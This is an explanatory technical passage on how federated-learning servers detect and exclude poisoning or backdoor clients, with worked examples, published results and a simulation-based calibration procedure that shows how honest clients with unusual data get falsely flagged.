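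Each gateway trains a small neural network that maps normal traffic into a sphere, and traffic mapped outside the sphere counts as an anomaly. After a warm-up period, the server measures the Euclidean distance from each gateway's new model to the previous global model. It fits two bell curves to these distances, assigns each gateway to one of them, and excludes the group with the larger average distance.

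The alternative uses the radius of each gateway's sphere instead of the distance, and excludes the group with the larger average radius. The radius measures how widely one client's traffic spreads, but does not measure how similar the group's members are to each other. Because it is a single number, the server can choose a group before collecting any models.

In the main test, 20 of the gateways were compromised and half of their training data was attack traffic. The table shows the average F1 score for detecting attacks over 20 runs, with its standard deviation:

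| Method | ToN_IoT | NF-UQ-NIDS | IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated training, nobody excluded | 0.948 ± 0.009 | 0.779 ± 0.025 | 0.630 ± 0.060 |
| Exclusion by distance | 0.969 ± 0.002 | 0.838 ± 0.010 | 0.823 ± 0.038 |
| Exclusion by radius | 0.968 ± 0.003 | 0.801 ± 0.024 | 0.790 ± 0.059 |
| Central training on clean data | 0.973 ± 0.003 | 0.831 ± 0.013 | 0.876 ± 0.071 |

Both rules identified the compromised gateways almost perfectly on ToN_IoT. On the other two datasets, the radius rule was clearly less reliable, its results varied more between runs, and its scores fluctuated more during training. Kamiguchi and Nishio therefore call it unstable and treat it as optional.

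The test was fairly easy for the distance rule because all the normal traffic came from a common pool. The paper leaves gateways with different kinds of normal traffic to future work. Each score is also the best its run reached at any point, and an operator without labelled data could not identify that point. After the warm-up, the server excludes a group in every round without testing whether two groups exist.

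### The tighter group

Attackers who work together often send similar updates. *RFLBAT* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) uses this to choose between clusters without assuming an honest majority. The server reduces the updates to two dimensions, removes extreme outliers and runs k-means. It then computes the typical cosine similarity within each cluster and keeps the cluster with the lowest value.

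This rule fails if honest clients resemble each other more than the attackers do. Suppose honest clients with similar data have an average similarity of 0.8, and attackers who each add separate random noise have an average similarity of 0.1. The server then discards the honest clients and keeps the attackers. If nobody is attacking, it still discards the clients whose updates are most alike.

*Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) scores each cluster by its tightness and size. For each client, the server finds the largest angle to any other member of its cluster. It averages these angles over the cluster and multiplies the average by the cluster's share of clients. The server then labels the cluster with the lower score bad and removes it. If 12 honest clients have an average angle of 60° and eight attackers have 30°, the scores are 0.6 × 60 = 36 and 0.4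 × 30 = 12, so the server removes the attackers. But if 14 honest clients have an average of 20° and six noisy attackers have 80°, the scores are 14 and 24, so it removes the honest clients.

When each client holds only one class, the method switches to a different rule, and the server removes the smaller of two clusters that are close together. In a test with handwritten digits, four of the ten clients that held 7s labelled them as 1s, and their updates formed a cluster close to that of the honest clients that held 1s. The rule works here only if more honest clients hold 1s than there are attackers.

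### The group less like known honest clients

A server with a trusted reference can label groups without counting their members. *EnCAgg* uses a few clients known to be honest as the reference. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) has the server rank updates by their error on its own loss function, which stands in for the true training objective, and use only the best ones. This method requires at least one honest client per round.

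Both approaches assume that the reference represents all honest clients. If every known honest client is a general hospital, the only children's hospital will look suspicious. A low error on clean data also does not rule out a backdoor.

Applying several rules at once does not necessarily make a label more reliable. In round B, which has no attacker, the four upper clients (8 to 10) form the group that is smaller, farther from the median, and tighter, with an average distance of 1.0 between members compared with 1.3 for the lower six. All three rules therefore wrongly label these four clients suspicious.

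### Tracing a backdoor with two scores

Jia and colleagues label clients after an attack has succeeded, when the server has more evidence. Their method, FLForensics, starts from an input that the finished model got wrong because of the attack, then works out which clients caused the error.

1. During training, the server saves the global model and every client's update at regular checkpoints, by default every ten rounds.

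2. When someone finds a misclassified input $x$ with the wrong answer $y$, the server computes an influence score for each client $i$:

$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^{\top} g_t^{(i)}$$

Here $w_t$ is the saved model, $g_t^{(i)}$ is the client's update, $\alpha_t$ is the server's learning rate and $\ell$ is the model's error when $y$ is treated as the correct answer. The score is positive if the client's updates made the wrong answer more likely.

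3. An honest client with many examples of class $y$ also scores high, because its updates push the model towards $y$ for any input. The server therefore computes a second score, $s'_i$, in the same way for a random input that it also labels $y$. Attackers should have a high first score and a low second one, while honest clients with many examples of $y$ should score high on both.

4. The server divides each score by its range, so that both count equally, and clusters the pairs with HDBSCAN. Clusters with a positive average $s_i$ are potentially malicious.

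5. For each of these clusters, it divides the total of $s'_i$ by the total of $s_i$. It flags the clusters whose ratio is no higher than the ratio for all potentially malicious clusters combined. It judges noise points individually against the same threshold.

Suppose 20 attackers have average scores of 10 and 1, and ten honest clients with many examples of $y$ have averages of 8 and 9. The combined ratio is (20 + 90)/(200 + 80) = 0.39. The server flags the attackers because their ratio is 0.1 and keeps the honest clients because theirs is 1.1.

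Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on five datasets with three attacks and 20% of clients malicious. It classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations, and at least 95% of clients in the others. It never flagged more than 3.8% of honest clients. With the first score alone, it flagged 10% to 16% of them in 13 of the 15 combinations. When 40% of clients were malicious, it missed 5% of the attackers and flagged no honest clients.

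The threshold is an average, so if any cluster is potentially malicious, at least one always falls at or below it. This is reasonable when an attack certainly caused the error, but it is a problem when the attack did not cause it. In one test the attackers' trigger was too small to work, and the server flagged none of the attackers and 12.5% of the honest clients. Jia and colleagues suggest that the server treat the input as an ordinary mistake if the two scores are similar in every potentially malicious cluster.

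Storing the checkpoints took 3 to 22 gigabytes. After finding the attackers, the server still has to retrain without them. In the combination where FLForensics missed the most attackers on CIFAR-10, retraining cut the attack success rate from 17.4% to 5.6% and raised accuracy from 81.9% to 82.8%.

### Dropping, down-weighting and banning

The mildest form of exclusion leaves the flagged group out of one round. An occasional mistake does little harm because the client returns in the next round, but so does an attacker.

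Giving flagged clients less weight, instead of excluding them, preserves some of the contribution of honest clients flagged by mistake. *FLARE* (2025) sets each client's weight using a reputation that combines scores for consistency over time, statistical anomalies and changes in behaviour. *AntiFLipper* (2025) compares the accuracy a client reports with the accuracy expected for its mix of labels, so that a client does not lose trust just because it has mostly difficult classes. A malicious client can make up the accuracy it reports, so the server also compares its output layer with those of its peers. Lower weight offers little protection against scaled-up updates, because an attacker with a weight of 0.3 can send an update ten times as long, so the server should shorten long updates before weighting them.

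Banning stops repeat offenders and removes the need to communicate with them. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Machine Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (2019), an early example, estimates each client's quality with a Hidden Markov Model, which infers a hidden state from a series of observations, and blocks clients that keep sending bad updates.

*DROP* uses a simpler penalty score. Each flag adds $p$ points and each round without a flag removes $r$, but the score cannot fall below zero. A client with a score above zero cannot contribute, and the server may permanently ban clients whose scores get too high. A client's score rises in the long run if the server flags it in more than $r/(p+r)$ of rounds. With $p = 3$ and $r = 1$, a single flag keeps a client out for three rounds, and a client flagged in more than a quarter of rounds is eventually excluded for good. This excludes an attacker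 who poisons every third round, if the server flags it each time, but also an honest hospital whose unusual data get it flagged at the same rate.

*FedTrident* (2026), which trains models to recognise road conditions from vehicle cameras, also tries to undo the harm. Each vehicle has a rating that rises or falls after every round, and the server bans the vehicle when its rating reaches a minimum. The server then subtracts the vehicle's past accepted updates from the model, divided by the number of participants in a round. This only partly repairs the model, because the subtraction can be too small and other vehicles have since trained on the corrupted model. For example, if the server accepted seven of ten updates, each had a weight of 1/7, so subtracting 1/10 of an update removes 70% of its contribution.

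A ban works only if the client cannot come back under a new name. FedTrident relies on certificates that let the server link a vehicle's updates during training.

### FedSurrogate: rescuing and replacing

FedSurrogate, Abacha and Cordeiro's three-stage backdoor defence, keeps every client in the average but replaces the parts of an update most likely to contain a backdoor.

The server first computes the average cosine distance between all pairs of clients for each layer and selects the five layers with the highest averages, where clients disagree most. It runs HDBSCAN on these layers alone. It provisionally trusts the largest cluster, which must contain more than half of the clients, and treats the other clients as suspects.

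The second stage corrects the status of clients that were wrongly trusted or wrongly suspected. The server scores how well each client's difference from the average model aligns with the average update, using a fixed set of layers, and averages the scores over rounds. It demotes trusted clients with unusually high scores and rescues suspects whose scores are no higher than the suspects' median or 0.4, whichever is lower. According to the description, however, honest clients have high scores, which contradicts demoting the highest scorers and rescuing the lowest. Anyone who reimplements the method should check the direction against the published code.

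In the third stage, the server finds the trusted or rescued client most similar to each client it still considers malicious. It copies the similar client's versions of the five selected layers into the malicious client's model and leaves the other layers unchanged. In the average, trusted clients have a weight of 1, rescued clients 0.7 and repaired models 0.3. With 12 trusted clients, four rescued and four repaired, the repaired models have 1.2 of the total weight of 16, or 7.5%.

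Abacha and Cordeiro tested 20 clients, four of them malicious, with skewed data. The table shows averages over three backdoor attacks:

| Data | Measure | No defence | FLAME | FedSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.1% | 83.3% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack success | 81.9% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 69.8% | 56.8% | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Attack success | 76.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

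FedSurrogate found at least 98.8% of malicious clients. It flagged 2% to 9% of honest clients on these two datasets and about 1% on two simpler ones. FLAME flagged 31% to 32% of honest clients. This is expected because its majority rule accepts 11 of 20 clients, and so rejects five of the 16 honest ones.

In the same comparison, FedGrad also flagged the wrong group. It looks for unusual output layers, but the attack hid its backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. FedGrad flagged 1% of the attackers and 98% of honest clients on CIFAR-10, and 1% of the attackers and 100% of honest clients on CIFAR-100. The attack then succeeded more than 99.9% of the time.

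When Abacha and Cordeiro added FedSurrogate's components one at a time, rescuing suspects raised accuracy the most, by 1.6 points. Correcting false alarms therefore helped more than the replacement that gives the method its name. FedSurrogate is weaker against an attack that poisons only a few layers, where it flagged 16.4% of honest clients on CIFAR-10. It also fails before attackers reach a majority, as the attack success rate stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% of clients malicious but rose to 15% at 40% and 75% at 45%.

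### What a wrong label costs

Suppose ten clients train a model with a single parameter. Seven honest clients each propose a change of +1, and three attackers each propose −1. Without a defence, the parameter changes by (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. If the server splits the clients correctly and removes the attackers, the parameter changes by +1. If the server removes the honest clients instead, the parameter changes by −1, and the attackers' share of the average rises from 30% to 100%. In that case, the false positive rate is 100%, and recall and precision are both zero.

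The response determines how much of this damage reaches the model:

| Response to the flagged group | Attackers flagged | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Drop it | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Give it a weight of 0.3 | 0.77 | −0.18 |
| Replace its layers, with a weight of 0.3 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The last row applies to the copied layers. When the label is wrong, the "trusted" clients are the attackers, so the server copies the attack into the honest models. A permanent ban would be worse, because the attackers would also control every later round.

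In this example, dropping the flagged group does better on average than no defence only if the label is right more than 70% of the time. If the server instead gives the group a weight of 0.3, the label has to be right only about 61% of the time. These thresholds apply only to rounds with an attack, and how far the server can trust a flag also depends on how often attacks occur.

A server that assumes an honest majority can prevent the worst case by flagging nobody whenever the suspicious group contains more than half of the clients. Here the model would move by 0.4 instead of −1. This limit would also have stopped FLDetector from removing 80 of 100 clients. It does not help in a round where the attackers are the majority, because the server can then flag the honest clients without exceeding the limit.

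## False alarms when clients' data differ

Limiting the size of the suspicious group keeps a false alarm from removing most of the federation, but it does not make false alarms less frequent. When clients hold different kinds of data, honest clients can form separate groups in every round, so a test for two clusters can correctly detect them even when no client is malicious.

### How different classes produce real clusters

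Suppose ten clients train a classifier for photos of cats, dogs, trucks and ships. Six of them have only cats and dogs, in equal numbers, and four have only trucks and ships. The output layer has one bias per class, a number that the model adds to that class's score for every photo. A training step changes the bias of class $c$ in proportion to $q_c - p_c$, where $q_c$ is the share of the client's photos in that class and $p_c$ is the average probability that the model currently gives it. An untrained model gives each class 25%, so the two kinds of client send these changes:

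| Client | Cat | Dog | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Trucks and ships | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The cosine distance is 0 within each group and 2 between the groups. The average silhouette is 1, the highest possible, although nobody is attacking. A malicious client with photos of cats and dogs that reversed its update would send the same four numbers as an honest client with photos of trucks and ships. The rest of the update depends on the photos' features and gives the server more information, but the two groups' updates oppose each other throughout the output layer.

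Both kinds of update get shorter as the model learns all four classes. But cosine distance ignores length, so the groups can stay far apart.

Round B of the earlier example is this situation with one score per client. A validity test that accepts the split gives the correct result, because round B does contain two groups. The server then makes the mistake of treating one of them as malicious. A more sensitive test would not help. More data per client would reduce training noise and separate the honest groups more clearly, so the server would raise more false alarms.

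Discarding one group does harm even without an attacker. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) gives an example in which clients hold either +1 or −1, and the two groups differ in size by at most one client. With nine clients, five of them holding −1, the true average is −0.11. Krum and the median both return −1, as would a server that kept only the larger cluster. In the paper's experiment without attackers, Krum, the median and a third robust rule matched ordinary training when all clients had similar data, but stayed below 90% accuracy when the data were uneven.

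### Who FedMAST rejects

Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, measured how often a recent detector makes this mistake. Their defence, FedMAST, computes 22 features of each update and combines them into several scores. It rejects clients in three ways:

- It flags a client if at least two of three scores are unusually high for the round.
- It flags a client whose updates drift steadily in one direction over many rounds.
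- It splits the clients into two clusters, starting from the two that are farthest apart, and keeps the cluster nearer to the historical average of accepted updates.

Under the third rule, FedMAST accepts the split only if both clusters have at least two clients and one cluster's centre is at least 1.5 times as far from the historical average as the other's. This test does not check for a gap between the clusters. If the scores in the three invented rounds measured distance from the historical average, the centres would be 3 and 12.5 in round A, 2.5 and 9 in round B, and 3 and 8 in round C. All three splits would pass, even though round C has no groups.

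Subramanian and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten in each round. In one series of tests, the attackers aligned each layer of their updates with honest ones, and the Dirichlet parameter was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. FedMAST kept the attack success rate at about 2% and accuracy between 95.6% and 95.9%, but it rejected 24% to 29% of honest updates. That rejection rate is for all three rules together, so the clustering may have caused only some of the false alarms.

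A few clients received a disproportionate share of the false alarms. In this series, the five clients that FedMAST rejected most often had a combined false positive rate of 82% to 93%. Across the six attacks in the main experiments, five clients accounted for 6.5% of honest updates but 33% of false alarms. FedMAST rejected 69% of the honest updates from these five clients, compared with about 10% of those from other clients.

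An unusual class mix does not explain this. In the test where Subramanian and colleagues examined the five clients' data, the largest class made up 43% of their examples on average, compared with 46% for all clients. They say only that these clients' natural variation resembles evidence of an attack, and suggest calibrating the detector separately for each client.

### Attackers inside the honest spread

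Uneven data also hide attackers. In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined 100 clients, one of which planted a backdoor, with CIFAR-10 images split among them using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3. The attacker's updates were slightly shorter than most honest ones, and in a two-dimensional plot of the clients' output layers, its models lay in the middle of the range. Honest clients looked more suspicious, especially those whose updates were long or varied a lot in length from round to round, and detectors misjudged these clients most often.

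Li and colleagues then compared several detectors. The table shows the share of malicious updates that each one found, followed by the share of honest updates that it flagged:

| Data | Dirichlet parameter | FLAME | DeepSight | Coward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 99%, 33% | 74%, 60% | 99%, 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 62%, 38% | 57%, 45% | 99%, 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 97%, 23% | 39%, 33% | 98%, 3% |
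| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 5%, 33% | 75%, 65% | 98%, 9% |

With one attacker and nine honest clients per round, the CIFAR-100 figures mean that FLAME rejected three clients on average at either level of unevenness. When the data were fairly similar, one of the three was nearly always the attacker. FLAME rejects the clients farthest from the others, and when the data were very uneven, all three were usually honest. It then caught the attacker only 5% of the time, whereas rejecting three clients at random would have caught it 30% of the time. DeepSight, which tries to keep small honest groups, flagged honest clients almost as often as attackers in every row.

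Li and colleagues' own method, Coward, tests each client's model separately instead of comparing clients' updates. Before each round, the server plants a harmless backdoor, called a watermark, by briefly training the global model on unrelated images. Honest training weakens the watermark only a little, but an attacker who plants a second backdoor with a different target largely overwrites it. The server flags any client whose returned model gives the watermark's answer on fewer than 5% of test images.

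This method changes the model that clients receive and looks only for backdoors. Uneven data still cause some errors, because training on very skewed data can also erase the watermark. When Li and colleagues raised the threshold from 1% to 20%, the false positive rate rose from about 1% to 14%. An attacker who tries to preserve the watermark by guessing its target can also sometimes evade detection. In the strongest such test, the server found 62.5% of malicious updates, but the backdoor succeeded only 23% of the time in the shared model.

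### Why no fixed threshold works

Replacing clusters with a threshold on each client's score still causes false alarms when clients' data differ. Suppose honest scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attackers' scores have mean 4 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2 flags 2.3% of honest clients and misses 2.3% of attackers. If the honest standard deviation doubles because the data are more uneven, the same threshold flags 16% of honest clients. Raising it to 4 brings the false positive rate back to 2.3%, but the server then misses half of the attackers. The server cannot tell which threshold is right, because it does not know how uneven the data are.

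Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, met this dilemma when using the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a client's neighbours with the density around the client itself. The score is about 1 for a client in a dense group and higher for an isolated one. They found that the best threshold changed with the data and the share of attackers, and that attackers who poisoned their data to different degrees had very different scores.

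The server therefore works in several passes. It removes the clients with the highest outlier scores and recalculates, which makes the remaining attackers stand out more because they have lost their malicious neighbours. If the data are uneven, it also lowers the threshold to the average outlier score of the clients whose average distance to the others is above the mean. This procedure achieved an average F1 score of 97.6% over 30 attack settings.

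However, some clients are always above the mean, even when everyone is honest. To avoid lowering the threshold in such rounds, the server first checks whether these clients' average distance exceeds a fixed limit. Someone therefore still has to choose this limit without seeing the clients' data. The server also needs clean test data to compare how the models respond.

Ben Ghali, Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2025), in *FedCLEAN*, criticise defences that flag every client whose score is above the average, because these reject nearly half of the clients when nobody attacks. They propose that the server instead sort the scores and accept clients from the lowest score upwards until the gap to the next score is at least 30% of the range of scores in that round. The server rejects all clients above that gap. If there is no such gap, it accepts everyone.

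The scores come from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct them. The server trains a copy of the model on 250 labelled examples and records the outputs of some of its layers. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct these outputs, then reconstructs the corresponding outputs of each client's model. The reconstruction error is the client's score, so a client looks suspicious only if its model differs from normal models in general, not just from the other clients' models.

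Ben Ghali and colleagues tested FedCLEAN with 100 clients, half of them in each round. The table shows how many honest clients the server flagged when nobody attacked:

| Data | Average as threshold (FedCAM) | FedCLEAN |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, two classes per client | 48.0% | 0.08% |
| Clothing, two classes per client | 47.5% | 0.68% |
| Digits, Dirichlet parameter 1 | 48.0% | 0.04% |
| Clothing, Dirichlet parameter 1 | 48.7% | 0.12% |

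When 30% of clients were malicious, FedCLEAN found all of them and flagged no honest clients. The four attacks were fairly crude, though. In one, the malicious clients multiplied their updates by ten.

FedCLEAN's rule, like any fixed limit on the largest gap, needs many clients per round. With ten clients, chance alone would produce a gap of 30% in about half of all rounds. The rule would also reject the four upper clients in round B.

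An attacker can exploit the rule with a decoy. Suppose honest clients score between 0.1 and 0.2 and an attacker scores 0.5. The range is 0.4, so the limit is 0.12, and the server rejects the attacker because the gap between its score and the highest honest score is 0.3. If a second attacker scores 2.0, the range grows to 1.9 and the limit to 0.57. The server now accepts the first attacker and rejects only the decoy.

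### When attackers are rare

The false positive rate matters more when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 clients are malicious and the server samples 100 per round. About 90% of rounds then contain no attacker, and the average round contains 0.1 attackers and 99.9 honest clients. A detector that finds every attacker and has a false positive rate of 5% will flag 0.1 attackers and about 5 honest clients per round, so its precision is 0.1/5.1, or about 2%. In general, if $s$ is the share of malicious clients, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false positive rate, then

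$$\text{precision} = \frac{r s}{r s + f(1-s)}$$

The table assumes perfect recall:

| Share of malicious clients | Rounds of 100 clients with no attacker | Precision if 5% of honest clients are flagged | Precision if 25% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 36% | 17% | 4% |
| 10% | almost none | 69% | 31% |
| 20% | almost none | 83% | 50% |

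The last two rows resemble most published experiments. Abacha and Cordeiro report that FedSurrogate's false positive rate stays below 10% with strongly non-IID data. If 0.1% of clients were malicious, a rate just under 10% would give a precision of only about 1%. A detector would need a false positive rate of 0.1% to reach a precision of 50% with the same share of malicious clients.

A test for two clusters helps if it works as designed, because the server then flags nobody in most rounds. Suppose the test detects every attack, the server flags only attackers in those rounds, and 5% of the other rounds produce a false alarm. About two-thirds of the alarms are then real. But if the server flags 30 honest clients in each false alarm, only about 7% of the flagged clients are malicious. These figures assume that honest clients form a single group. If they form two, a correct test will raise an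 alarm in nearly every round.

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) estimate that an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of clients in a large federation of phones if they can only corrupt training data, and at most 0.01% if they control the update itself. Earlier studies of untargeted attacks had assumed 20% to 50%. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. The researchers also consider direct manipulation of updates unlikely among banks or hospitals, which have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software.

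These estimates assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, point out that some federations cannot, especially those that run on third-party software. One machine can imitate many phones with free emulators, and an attacker can rent hijacked cameras or routers. In such systems they consider a share above 10% possible. The same detector could therefore be useful in one federation and mostly harmful in another, and the operator's control over who joins may matter more than the choice of clustering method.

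Shejwalkar and colleagues also measured how much damage these rarer attackers can do. When 0.1% of clients had corrupted data, plain averaging on CIFAR-10 lost only 1.5 points of accuracy (86.6% to 85.1%). When 0.01% of clients were attackers who controlled their updates, it lost 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 points on FEMNIST. Shortening long updates protected the model as well as much more elaborate defences did, without excluding any clients. But these results are for attacks on overall accuracy, which a successful backdoor barely changes.

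### The same clients every time

FedMAST's false positive rate of 25% was spread very unevenly across honest clients. Under the same attack with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3, it rejected 83% of the updates from five honest clients and 19% of those from the others. Each client takes part in about 20 of 200 rounds, so the five had about three updates accepted each, while the others had about 16. Overall accuracy was 95.7% before the attack began and 95.3% at the end, but it is a poor measure of how well the model works on those five clients' data. FLAME's test with uneven data has the same weakness.

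Exclusion may also reinforce itself. If the server rejects a client's updates, the model learns little from that client's data and keeps making many errors on it. These errors make the client's next update longer, and detectors tend to misclassify clients with long updates.

*FUSE* (2026) measured which honest clients a length check rejects in "q-fair" federated learning, which tries to help clients on whose data the model performs badly by giving them more weight. The check rejected 22% to 36% of the updates from the worst-served fifth of honest clients, and up to 92% under one attack, while catching only 61% to 69% of malicious updates. The paper's own method rejected at most 10% of the same honest updates and caught 86% to 99.8% of the malicious ones, apart from one attack on news articles, where it could not separate the two. At least in that setting, then, detecting malicious updates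 does not require rejecting so many honest ones.

Overall accuracy can hide this harm because the affected classes may be a small part of the test data. *BOBA* (2022), a defence for clients with uneven classes, therefore also reports the largest fall in recall for any one class. By this measure, Multi-Krum noticeably harmed some classes, although its overall accuracy was usually good.

In security applications, the data that gets filtered out may be the most important. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) considers networks that jointly train a model to recognise cyberattacks, some of which have occurred on only a few of the networks. If clients add noise to their updates for privacy, updates based on rare attacks can become hard to tell from malicious ones. A server that filters out such updates would train a model that misses rare attacks.

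Evidence from medicine is thinner. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) tested robust averaging rules on three clinical datasets with four or six hospitals. In one test, breast cancer data was divided by region and one attacker used the "A Little Is Enough" attack. Under most rules, the model's overall ranking of patients by survival improved by 1 to 3 points, but it got 3 to 9 points worse for the honest region that lost most. With the median, the South lost 14 to 17 points depending on which region attacked, but its test data contained only four deaths, so the paper presents this as a remark, not a finding. These rules also do not cluster clients, although, like clustering, they favour updates near the middle.

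### Comparing a client with its own past

KeTS compares each client's update only with its earlier ones, so a client with rare but stable data looks ordinary. Each client's trust score starts at 1, and after each round the server subtracts a tenth of the penalty described earlier, which grows with the difference between the client's last two updates. The server permanently removes any client whose score reaches zero. It also looks for a dip in the distribution of trust scores and averages only the updates from clients above the dip.

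When nobody attacked, accuracy with KeTS stayed close to that of plain averaging. It was 71.2% with KeTS and 71.4% with plain averaging on Fashion-MNIST, and 62.2% and 63.3% on CIFAR-10. Gangwal and colleagues judge the method by accuracy, so these figures do not show how many honest clients it removed.

In KeTS, a client never regains lost trust, so small penalties add up. A client that takes part in all 50 rounds of the CIFAR-10 experiment avoids removal only if its average penalty stays below about 0.2. An honest client could run out of trust if its updates vary a lot, for instance because it has little data. Removing it may matter a great deal because, as Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge, one client can hold most of the examples of a class.

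An honest client can also be flagged when its data change abruptly. Gangwal and colleagues tested attackers who stopped attacking and began to train honestly, and KeTS removed them because their updates changed direction. A hospital that opens a new ward could produce a similar change. *FLTracer* (2023) estimates each client's normal state and looks for sudden departures from it. The paper acknowledges that this excludes honest clients whose data change abruptly. In return, the method's average false positive rate with non-IID data was below 2.7%, and it found more than 96.8% of attackers.

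KeTS also misses the consistent sign-flippers described earlier. Against them, a model protected by KeTS reached only 30% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. An extended version reached 73% by also comparing each update with the previous global update, but it requires an honest majority and brings back the comparison with other clients that made unusual clients look suspicious.

### Grouping clients by data first

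The server can instead treat honest clients as several groups and look for attackers within each one. *Robust Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Malicious Attacks* (Alharbi, 2025) presents Robust Federated Clustering, a method for highly uneven data that groups similar client models and combines them around several centres instead of one. The aim is to isolate malicious updates while keeping the differences between honest clients. In the earlier example, the clients with trucks and ships would form their own group, and the server would compare them only with one another.

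If the server compares clients only within groups that have similar data, each group needs its own honest majority. When 100 clients form five groups of 20, attackers need only 11 members to control one group, even if 89% of all clients are honest. Small groups also give the server little to compare. In a group of two, it can see that the members differ but not which one is at fault, and the only children's hospital in the federation would have no other client to be compared with. Testing more groups produces more false alarms too. If a test with a 5% error rate is applied independently to five groups, at least one false alarm occurs in about 23% of rounds.

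Grouping also doesn't solve the problem of a group made up entirely of attackers. If the server keeps every cohesive group, it keeps the attackers too, but if it rejects groups that look different, it can again reject honest clients whose data differ. Knowing each client's type of data in advance would help, but the server has to rely on what clients report, and malicious clients can lie.

### Waiting for repeated flags

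Requiring several flags before excluding a client removes most false alarms that happen by chance. Suppose the server excludes a client only if it flagged at least three of the client's last five updates. If each honest update has an independent 5% chance of a flag, only 0.12% of honest clients are excluded. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and flagged every time, precision rises from 2% to about 46%.

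But an unusual client's flags tend to recur because they share a cause, the client's data. At the rates FedMAST showed with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3, an ordinary honest client with a 19% chance of a flag would meet the condition about 5% of the time. One of the five unlucky clients, with an 83% chance, would meet it 96% of the time. Requiring repeated flags therefore protects typical clients but makes the exclusion of unusual ones nearly certain. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that permanently removing detected clients can exclude honest ones.

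Waiting for three flags also gives attackers time. A client that attacks once and then behaves well never collects three flags, although a single scaled-up update can be enough to plant a backdoor in the model. In a federation that samples 100 of 10,000 clients per round, each client returns about once every 100 rounds, so collecting three flags takes at least about 200 rounds. The rule therefore suits small federations where every client takes part in every round. There, the server can also contact a repeatedly flagged client and ask about its data before excluding it.

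## Checking the whole detector before relying on it

How often a detector flags honest clients depends on the federation, so an operator should test the complete procedure on a federation like its own before letting it exclude anyone. A simulation is the simplest way. The operator divides a public dataset among simulated clients, makes some of them malicious, and can then compare every flag with the truth. The tests build on one another:

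1. Run the detector with honest clients only, so that every flag is a false alarm.
2. Use these runs to set the cut-off of the validity test, so that the operator chooses the false alarm rate.
3. Add attackers and vary one condition at a time to find where detection fails.
4. Test attackers who know the detector and keep their updates close to honest ones.
5. Repeat the tests with the clustering switched off and any other protection left on, to see how much the clustering adds.

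### Rounds without an attacker

In each honest round, the operator should record whether the validity test accepted a split and which clients the server flagged. The operator can then see whether false alarms fall on the same few clients, as they did with FedMAST. Each run should start from an untrained model, because testing late in training, as FLAME did, could hide the harm of rejecting honest clients.

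Suppose a federation has ten clients with one score each, and the server accepts a split if the average silhouette is above a cut-off. The operator simulates 19 complete training runs without attackers, each with a different random division of the data, and records the highest silhouette in each run. The four highest of these values are 0.88, 0.85, 0.84 and 0.83.

If the operator sets the cut-off at 0.88, a new run of the same kind has a 5% chance of any false alarm. The new run is equally likely to take any place among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of containing the highest silhouette. In general, if the cut-off is the $k$-th highest value from $N$ runs, then

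$$P(\text{at least one false alarm in a new run}) = \frac{k}{N+1}$$

With the fourth-highest value, 0.83, as the cut-off, the chance is 4/20, or 20%. Round A of the earlier example, with two obvious attackers, has a silhouette of 0.84, so the server would detect the attack with a cut-off of 0.83 but miss it with 0.88.

Taking one value per run is safer than pooling all rounds. The same clients with the same data take part throughout a run, so 100 rounds from one run provide much less independent evidence than 100 runs.

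The calculation holds only if the real federation resembles the simulated ones. The operator should calibrate with the most uneven data it considers plausible, and recalibrate if the number of clients per round changes. If honest clients form separate groups, as in the example with cats and trucks, no cut-off will help and the operator needs a different statistic. Calibrating on real rounds is risky because they may already contain an attacker, who would raise the cut-off.

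The operator should then check the cut-off on fresh runs, because the false alarm rate from the runs used to set it would make the detector look better than it is.

### Adding attackers

A practical plan starts from one standard setting and changes one condition at a time:

| Condition | Values to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Similar; Dirichlet parameters of 1, 0.5 and 0.1; a dataset with natural differences between clients | Uneven data cause false alarms and hide attackers |
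| Attackers | One; 10%; 20%; 30%; just under half | A lone attacker has a silhouette of zero, and majority rules fail near half |
| Clients per round | 10; 20; 100 | Chance gaps are wider in small rounds |
| Random seed | At least five per setting, preferably 20 | A detector can fail badly in a few runs |

This gives 11 settings, or 55 runs per attack with five seeds. Testing every combination would take 375 runs. If a detector fails in one run out of ten, a test with five seeds will miss the failure 59% of the time, and a test with 20 seeds will miss it 12% of the time.

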